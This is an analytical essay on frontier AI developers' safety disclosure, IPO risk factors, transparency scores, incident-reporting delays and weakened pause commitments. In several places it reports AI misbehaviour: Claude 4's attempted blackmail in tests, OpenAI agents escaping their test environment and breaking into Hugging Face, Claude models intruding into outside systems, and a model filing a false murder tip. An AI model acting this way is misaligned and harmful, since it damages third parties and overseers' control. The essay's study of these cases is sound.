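Anthropic's system cards had already covered much of this, including models' awareness of being tested. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* pointed out that the company presented some past events as possibilities, such as attempted blackmail by Claude 4, reported in May 2025. This can mislead investors, but Anthropic had published the blackmail results itself. It also gave real cases in the filing, including a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets in 2025.

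The newer material in the prospectus was about the company rather than its models. It covered subjects that a system card has little reason to include, such as insurance and how the release schedule affects revenue. Readers could see in one document both the risks and the financial reasons for taking them.

In its draft prospectus, Anthropic gave no figure for its safety spending. It called safety work "resource-intensive", described the returns as unclear, and said the work competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Reuters said in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) that the public version confirmed its earlier reports on the draft.

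In September, Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July. The figure covers only one week and leaves out salaries, so it is not a budget. It also excludes the computing power that serves customers, so safety's share of all computing power could be much smaller. An annual figure in the audited accounts would be more useful, but accounting rules require a company to report only its total research and development spending.

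### SpaceX's shorter list

SpaceX gave 38 of its prospectus's 277 pages (14%) to risk factors, compared with 28% for Anthropic. SpaceX also had to cover rockets, satellites and a social network in those pages.

The summary of risk factors in SpaceX's *S-1/A* has 25 items. The three that are mainly about AI concern regulation of its AI products, its need for power and processors, and the difficulties of a recently formed business. None of the 25 mentions the risk that a model might escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

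SpaceX was more specific about harm that had already caused it trouble. *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes a draft in which the company reported allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images of real people without their consent, and sexualised images of children. SpaceX warned that investigations could lead to it losing access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company later listed the "Spicy" mode of Grok, xAI's chatbot, as a risk in its filing.

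One group of researchers estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images. Most of the people harmed had no connection to SpaceX's investors, but the harm became material once regulators could shut the company out of a market. No regulator is investigating a catastrophe that has not happened yet. AI was a large enough part of SpaceX's plans to deserve more attention. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reported that the company told investors AI made up 93% of a potential market of $28.5 trillion.

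Four days after the shares began trading, SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC about a different omission. SpaceX had not mentioned that many of xAI's co-founders left after the merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

SpaceX may also have less to fear from lawsuits. Its bylaws send some shareholder claims to mandatory arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court, and the company warned that this could limit shareholders' ability to pursue claims. It also requires shareholders to own a large stake before they can sue on the company's behalf. *Letter to SpaceX*, by Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, officials responsible for large public pension funds, cites analysts who think these thresholds effectively eliminate such suits. Weaker legal threats could explain the shorter list, but so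 could a different view of the danger or different lawyers, and two filings are too few to tell.

### Candour or self-protection?

Few companies, if any, have told buyers of their shares that their type of product could end humanity. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research told the Associated Press that this transparency is one of the benefits of US capital markets. The filing may also influence what other developers disclose, as the title of *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) suggests. OpenAI is likely to file next, and Sam Altman has publicly called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". If OpenAI's prospectus made the danger sound much smaller, investors could quote Altman against it.

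Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that AI developers' recent calls for caution seemed designed to win over investors before the share offerings. He also said that presenting themselves as the safest choice could help large laboratories keep out smaller rivals.

Mowshowitz made almost the opposite complaint. He thinks most of the document is repetitive boilerplate, and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. He noted that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Newsbeast, a Greek news site summarising a Politico report, similarly described Anthropic as attributing the existential warning to researchers and policymakers. That wording is oddly distant, since Anthropic's own chief executive and head of alignment science are among the people giving the warning.

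Events soon supported part of this criticism. Mowshowitz understood the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but within weeks of going public it delayed its next training run on its own. Securities law may encourage companies to understate such intentions. A developer that promises investors a specific safety budget or a pause before each release can be sued if it breaks the promise, whereas courts usually treat a general commitment to responsible development as too vague to sue over. So lawyers have good reason to add warnings and remove specific promises.

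The warnings did not put many investors off. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*) that "model misbehavior" gave small investors reason to question whether Anthropic could keep growing, but the company still sold its shares above the planned price range. Buyers may have already known about the dangers or treated the warnings as routine. The price suggests that this type of disclosure costs a developer little money. Readers also learn little from it about how careful that developer is, because a reckless company could copy all 93 pages, whereas test results and spending figures would be harder to copy.

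### After the shares are listed

A prospectus describes the company at one moment. After that, a listed US company must keep filing reports with the SEC:

| Report | When it is due | What the company must include about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Form 10-K | Every year | Its material risks |
| Form 10-Q | After each of the first three quarters | Material changes to those risks |
| Form 8-K | Usually within four business days of certain events | Material cybersecurity incidents, but AI safety incidents are not a category of their own |

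Anthropic's first annual report should be due around the end of March 2027. If the company sells more new shares to the public, Section 11 will also apply to that sale.

Leaving an incident out of these reports can be expensive. In 2018 Alphabet told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. Investors sued, alleging that executives already knew about a software bug that had exposed private data from Google+, its social network. A federal appeals court let the main claims go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

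An AI incident may call for a faster report on Form 8-K if it fits the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If OpenAI had been a listed company at the time of the Hugging Face attack, its models' escape from their test environment might have qualified, but the damage at Hugging Face alone probably would not have. A model that helped a customer plan a biological attack would not qualify either, because no break-in would have occurred.

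A broader Nasdaq rule requires listed companies to promptly disclose material information that would reasonably be expected to affect the value of their shares. They can sometimes delay disclosure if they can keep the information confidential.

All of these duties depend on materiality, and the company is the first to judge what is material. An incident that cost Anthropic $100 million would equal about 0.6% of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. The company might reasonably consider this immaterial unless the incident also threatened its reputation or forced it to withdraw a model. In September, OpenAI admitted that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, which would almost certainly be immaterial. A near miss might cost nothing, however alarming the engineers found it, so a duty to report one would probably have to come from AI safety laws.

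Securities law also applies to what a listed developer publishes elsewhere, including its system cards. Investors who lose money can sue over a false statement there if they can show the company made it knowingly or recklessly. But in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they cannot use the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), to sue over pure silence. A developer is therefore in much the same position as Milgrom's salesman. Omitting a bad test result is legally safer than misreporting it, provided the omission does not make the rest of the system card misleading.

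## How much companies reveal, and whether ownership explains it

Because the law does not punish many omissions, what outsiders learn about AI models depends heavily on what developers choose to publish. Researchers from Stanford and other universities count the facts each developer makes public, while the Future of Life Institute asks experts to judge each developer's safety practices. Comparing their scores with each company's ownership structure gives a rough test of whether structure affects disclosure, though neither group set out to study ownership.

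### Counting what companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer could earn one point on each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its risks; and 36 concern what happens after release. The index mostly measures openness, not safety, because a developer earns the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for publishing a reassuring one.

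The researchers asked each of 23 companies for a report on its main model. Seven sent one, and the researchers used public documents to write reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond with corrections or new information, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two smaller companies that also sell mainly to businesses, came next. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Mistral got 18, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney got 14 each. The average was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

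Companies published least about the size and contents of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points. The next lowest scores were 25% for how much people use their models, 26% for computing power, 29% for the models' effects on the world, 31% for where the training data came from and 32% for risks.

Companies were much more willing to publish what their models can do than what risks they pose. Twelve of the 13 published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published the results of risk tests when they released their models. Only three companies showed how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits.

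Some companies gave commercial reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages. Google said that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets to competitors and help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its models. These are the disclosure costs that Jovanovic and Verrecchia described, and they seem to rise with the value of the model. Developers revealed the least about the computing power used in training for the models that probably needed the most.

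### Why the average fell

Much of the 17-point fall since 2024 comes from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers replaced 55 and altered the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it must list the ones it specifically trained the model to have. A company could therefore publish the same information as the year before and still lose points.

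The index also scored a different set of companies in 2025. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined with an average score of 21.5, while five companies that had averaged a little over 60 dropped out. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell from about 55 to 49, so about two-thirds of the fall in the overall average came from the change in companies.

That leaves an average fall of six points, but the results varied widely. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and the other four lost fewer than 10 each.

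Scores also depend on who writes the report. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54, compared with 25 for those that left it to the researchers. A company can use its report to reveal something new, and outsiders overlook some information that is already public. When the researchers had an AI agent search for the same information, it found relevant material they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral and Anthropic were among those that stopped, so their scores may understate what they were willing to reveal, although not writing a report is also a way of revealing less.

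The best evidence of a real decline is information that companies used to publish and no longer do. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. It described in some detail how it detected and punished misuse of GPT-4, but barely covered the subject in the system card for its o3 model. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta stopped listing the kinds of behaviour it tried to prevent. These examples are few, but stricter scoring cannot explain them.

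The 2025 edition, published in December, appears to be the latest. It scored models such as Claude 4, o3 and Llama 4, which are now well out of date.

### Grading safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and relies more on judgement. Its summer edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

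Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers criticised the leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause development.

The grades for information sharing were higher. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba and xAI got a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D−.

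Only some of this domain's ten indicators measure what a company publishes, such as its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a chatbot), its specification of how a model should behave, and its reports of serious incidents. Companies also get credit for signing international commitments, answering the institute's survey, supporting AI safety laws or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts and a behaviour specification. Google DeepMind published neither and still got a B−, so the other indicators evidently have a large effect on the grade.

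The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling whether a company that reports little safety work is doing little or just not disclosing it.

### Setting the scores beside ownership

| Company | Ownership when scored | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Information sharing, 2026 | Overall safety grade, 2026 |
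|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; the Trust elects some or most directors | 46 | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Controlled by a nonprofit; a public benefit corporation since October 2025 | 35 | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company; two founders hold most of the votes | 41 (Google) | B− | C |
| Meta | Listed company; the founder holds most of the votes | 31 | D+ | D+ |
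| Z.ai | For-profit company | Not scored | D | D− |
| Alibaba | Listed for-profit company | 26 | D | D− |
| xAI | For-profit company; part of SpaceX since February 2026 | 14 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company owned by a hedge fund | 32 | D− | F |
| Mistral | Private for-profit company | 18 | D− | F |

The two companies with mission guardians, Anthropic and OpenAI, had the two highest overall scores in the safety index. If the nine companies had finished in random order, the chance of those two taking the top two places would be

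(2/9) × (1/8) = 1/36, or about 3%.

The transparency index weakens this apparent evidence for protective structures, because Anthropic and OpenAI average 40.5 on it and the other 11 companies average 40.7.

The tie hides a large difference in what they disclose:

| Topic in the transparency index | Anthropic | OpenAI | Average of the other 11 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 27% |
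| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 29% |
| Sources of training data | 25% | 8% | 33% |
| Computing power | 0% | 0% | 30% |

Anthropic and OpenAI revealed more than most companies about the dangers of their models and less than most about what went into them. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that care about safety and have secrets to protect from competitors. But the first two topics have only five indicators each, so a single answer changes a topic's score by 20 percentage points.

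IBM is the best example of a company that is open without having mission guardians. It is an ordinary listed company, yet it earned every point on risks and was the only developer to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. IBM probably has less to lose from openness, though. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, which is tiny by the standards of the largest developers, so rivals have less to gain from its secrets. A small model is also less likely to produce an alarming test result.

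IBM's disclosure may have more to do with its customers than its owners. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 on the transparency index. Those that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 22.5. This supports the argument that business customers lead companies to disclose more. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

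Being listed on a stock exchange has no clear effect on disclosure. The five listed companies averaged 46 and the eight private ones 37, counting xAI as private, as it was in 2025. IBM accounts for the whole difference, since the listed companies' average falls to 34 without it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have other things in common besides their mission guardians. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the two companies got the same result on 85 of the 100 transparency indicators. People who are worried about AI may be more likely to set up a protective structure and more willing to publish risks. If so, companies with such structures would tend to disclose more even if the structures had no effect on disclosure.

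A company that changed its structure but kept the same people would help separate the two explanations. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 comes closest. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI 2.10 in July 2025, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, and OpenAI scored 2.28 a year later. Over the same period, Google DeepMind rose from 1.76 to 2.01 and Meta from 1.06 to 1.32 without any comparable change, so the restructuring had no obvious effect in either direction. It is a weak test of nonprofit control, though, because the nonprofit controlled OpenAI before and after.

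xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65 over the same year, during which it became part of SpaceX. It had already given up its benefit status before the first of those scores, so that change cannot explain the fall. It also did not answer the institute's survey in 2026, having answered in every earlier edition.

OpenAI's score in the transparency index fell from 49 to 35 between 2024 and 2025, although a nonprofit controlled the company throughout. Some of the fall came from the stricter indicators, but OpenAI also withdrew information it had published before, and nonprofit control was evidently not enough to prevent that.

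The safety index also relies on circular reasoning. One of the four indicators in its governance domain is whether a company's legal structure allows it to put safety before profit. According to the reviewers' evidence sheet, benefit corporation status and similar arrangements can "override short-term financial pressures", which is the claim in dispute. Anthropic's B for governance is therefore not evidence that its structure works.

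The order at the top stays the same without the governance domain, which includes the credit for structure. Anthropic then scores about 2.6, OpenAI 2.3 and Google DeepMind 2.1. But reading about the Trust might have led reviewers to score Anthropic more generously in other domains too.

The scores are consistent with mission guardians making companies somewhat more open about risk, but the founders' motives alone could explain them equally well. Two companies are far too few to tell these explanations apart.

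### System cards that arrive late

Neither index measures exactly how long customers wait for safety information. A system card helps customers most on the day a model comes out, because they can use it to decide whether to adopt the model and what precautions to take. If the company publishes the card weeks later, many will already have built the model into their products.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25, 2025. It published a model card, its name for a system card, 22 days later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published one about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

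A nonprofit controls one of these four companies and founders control the other three, so lateness is not limited to one type of owner. Some of the reasons they gave may have been sound, since an experimental release is supposed to be provisional and a model that adds few new abilities may add few new dangers. But the developer decides which label applies, and customers can use an "experimental" model just as they would any other.

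Even a system card published on release day may come too late for dangers that arise inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use. The attack on Hugging Face began with OpenAI's internal tests of an unreleased model, so a system card published at release would have come out too late to warn anyone.

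### How long it takes to hear about an incident

The delay between an incident and its publication consists of the time the developer takes to notice what happened and then to decide to tell people. The table counts the days from the start of each incident to the developer's own public account.

| Incident | Began | Developer recognised it | Developer published it | Days from start to publication |
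|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude sends a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | July 18, 2026 | September 28 | October 9 | 83 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 9, 2026 | July 20 | July 21 | 12 |
| Earlier activity by OpenAI's agents that led up to the break-in | May 7, 2026 | Unclear | August 5 | 90 |
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | April 2026 (the earliest) | Unclear | July 30 | 91 to 120 |

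In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

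Anthropic took 72 days to find the false homicide tip its AI model had sent to Philadelphia police, another nine to tell the police and two more to publish a report. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. It then disclosed the incident even though the police had been unaware of the tip and might never have connected it to the company. Anthropic had no obvious commercial gain from coming forward, except perhaps a reputation for honesty.

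OpenAI looks much faster by this measure, but it had less choice because the victim, Hugging Face, published first. The intrusion lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in by an autonomous system of AI agents without naming OpenAI.

Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI worked out that it was responsible. On the day of Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether it had been affected by the attack. On July 20, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible.

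Paganini (2026), summarising a Reuters report, writes that the FBI already knew about the break-in by then. OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long, so its prompt disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than Anthropic's report on the Philadelphia tip.

The count also makes OpenAI's disclosure look faster because it starts with the break-in. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27, 24 days before the announcement. The agents' activity went back further. On August 5, two OpenAI employees told a security conference that the origins of the breach dated from May 7, Fortune (2026) reported. The public therefore learned fairly quickly who was responsible, but waited another two weeks to learn how long the problem had been developing.

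Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models nine days after OpenAI's announcement. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, lists three occasions on which Claude models reached the internet during tests and got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic explained that it had told Claude the test was a simulation with no internet access. The access was real because of a misunderstanding with the company running the tests. Here too, nobody outside the company seems to have publicly identified Anthropic before it came forward, though the earliest case was at least three months old by then.

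Anthropic has also disclosed mistakes in its own safety reporting. It let contractors hold 133 million conversations with its models while filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company's first risk report, in February 2026, overlooked the platforms the contractors used. Anthropic later corrected the report, raising its assessment of the risk its models had posed that month from "very low" to "low". It thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, but said finding it was a reason to think other unknown problems were more likely.

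A company that cared only about looking safe would have had little reason to publish that correction. The correction also shows how limited the transparency scores are, because the original report would have counted as disclosure even though it missed the problem.

These cases cannot show whether mission guardians make companies disclose incidents faster, because all of them come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders also don't know how many other incidents there were. Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year a model it was using internally had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted environment it was meant to stay in. In a second letter, on September 2, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered that question or released the logs he had requested. Without that number, outsiders can work out how quickly Anthropic published the incidents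 it disclosed, but not what share of all its incidents they represent.

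## Safety promises under competition

The most demanding promise in a safety framework was that a developer would stop if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each published a version of it between 2023 and early 2025. All four have since weakened it, and their stated reasons concern competitors more than investors.

### Old and new wording

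WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the reviewers behind the Future of Life Institute's July index accused all four companies of "moving the goalposts". In an interview for *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, said that Anthropic and OpenAI had made their promises to pause conditional on what competitors do, while Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely".

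| Developer | Earlier promise | Later position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind the models | February 2026: promises to delay only in circumstances that depend on competitors | A careful developer that pauses alone may leave the world less safe |
| OpenAI | December 2023: release nothing above "medium" risk after safeguards, and develop nothing further above "high" | April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The rival's release may have changed the risk that OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent |
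| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put release or development on hold, or take other measures, if a model nears a danger level before safeguards are ready | February 2025: may follow its framework only if others adopt similar rules; by July 2026 no promise to pause, according to Nong | Some safeguards do little for society unless every developer uses them |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model whose "critical" risk it cannot reduce | By July 2026 no promise to pause, according to Nong | None in Krishan's account |

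Under the new clause in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax a requirement only if it confirms that the risk has really changed, publicly discloses the adjustment, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But in a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger level without equivalent safeguards. The policy therefore allowed a possible exception based on competitors'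 actions, but did not yet make the commitment itself conditional on them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to delay until its own safeguards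 are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if three developers are a few months apart and one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but that leaves the decision entirely to the company.

The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. By July, it had to be able to replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress had to double for reasons that probably included automated research. Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to define, which is believable, but the exact wording matters because a recent estimate is close to the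 threshold. The evaluator METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and METR's researchers attribute much of the speed-up to AI.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. Test results were ambiguous, so the company often could not say whether a model had crossed a danger level. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build, since a RAND study found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports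 that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Anthropic says it made the change before reaching the higher danger levels so that it would not have to define them in a way that made compliance easy. That is more honest than keeping the promise and quietly lowering the standard. But a promise to stop is useful only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point approached. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

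Anthropic strengthened its disclosure commitments when it weakened its promise to stop. It now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, explain any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry, and in some cases submit the report to outside reviewers. Since April, the Trust has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers. The board approves changes to the policy itself after consulting the trustees, who have no veto.

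### Two explanations

Companies could weaken safety promises because their owners want profit, or because their leaders fear that a less careful rival will build the most powerful AI first. These motives are hard to separate because the same models bring in revenue and keep a developer ahead of its rivals. A leader who stands to gain billions may also find it easy to believe that rivals are reckless.

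Events in February 2026 fit both views. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and raised $30 billion from investors that month. Krishan writes that it also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract, which a company interested only in revenue would be unlikely to do.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the standard model of such a race. Each team has a capability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI avoids disaster with probability s.

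A team values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. Enmity may come from lost profit, but also from pride or dislike of what the rival would do with the technology.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore overtakes when

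s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

So the leader chooses a safety level of at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance is 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

In the model, adding teams can increase the danger. Letting teams learn how capable they and their rivals are can also increase it, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to take risks. This complicates the case for disclosure a little, since publishing how powerful a new AI system is could speed up a race, but the result gives no reason to withhold information about safeguards.

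### A developer that doesn't care about profit

The fear of a careless rival can be shown more simply with two equally capable companies, A and B, that can each be careful or fast. A cares only about avoiding a catastrophe. It believes that its own AI would carry a 5% risk if it were careful and 20% if it were fast, and that B's would carry 15% and 40%. A fast company beats a careful one, and if both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of finishing first. A then estimates the risk of catastrophe as follows:

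| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10% | 40% |
| **A is fast** | 20% | 30% |

A should be careful if B is careful, but if B is fast, A reduces the risk from 40% to 30% by also being fast, even though it gains nothing from winning. A should therefore cut safety whenever it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. If B thinks the same about A, both may cut safety and face a 30% risk when they could have had 10%.

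Now suppose that A's owners also profit from finishing first, and value that as much as removing 30 percentage points of risk. If B is careful, going fast raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, which is worth 15 points to the owners and adds only 10 points of risk. A now goes fast whatever B does. With the other numbers unchanged, this holds whenever finishing first is worth more than 20 points to the owners.

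Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does. This description fits only the version with profit. Without profit, A would keep any agreement that it could trust B to keep.

The fear also depends on A believing that it is safer than B. If A thought the two were equally dangerous at the same speed, it would gain nothing by going fast. In the example, each company thinks the other's fast model is twice as dangerous as its own, so at least one of them must be wrong.

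### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

Support for binding rules that also cover rivals would suggest that a developer is driven by fear rather than profit, since a profit-driven developer should resist any rule that costs it money. Dario Amodei has called for laws that would block the training or release of dangerous models without better safeguards. The Los Angeles Times reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had echoed an earlier call for a coordinated slowdown. These statements are modest evidence of fear, because a large developer can also gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. The index's reviewers were unimpressed because the companies' calls did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would judge whether the conditions had been met. Agreeing to a specific trigger and an outside judge would be much more convincing.

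Another test of the race explanation is whether companies keep safety measures that cost money but don't slow research, such as publishing finished test results. Fear of losing the race gives them no reason to cut these measures. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause but published more, which fits the race explanation fairly well. Companies that withhold risk results they already have must have some other reason, such as avoiding lawsuits or lost sales.

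What developers do when they are ahead would also help show their motives. A developer that fears AI's dangers should use part of its lead for safety, while one that cares about profit should use it to sell. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise hostile to Anthropic, reports that Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that account is right, the delay is some of the better evidence that Anthropic will give up a commercial advantage.

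All four companies weakened their safety promises within about a year and a half despite having very different ownership structures, which suggests that the competition they all faced was an important cause. According to Nong, the two companies with mission guardians retained conditional promises, while the other two retained none. This is what we would expect if guardians made a small difference, but four companies are too few to rule out chance.

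The fear may be exaggerated, at least about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each release for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might hardly shrink. But this reasoning does not apply to competition between American developers.

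### The pauses of 2025 and 2026

Developers have held back models several times, including while the old promises were in force. In February 2025, staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic was closing a funding round at a valuation of more than $61 billion, and rivals were preparing their own releases. Amodei ordered more tests anyway, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg report. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it, so it is unknown what Anthropic would have done if the tests had gone badly.

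OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were longer and mostly followed accidents. Its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Axios reported that Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

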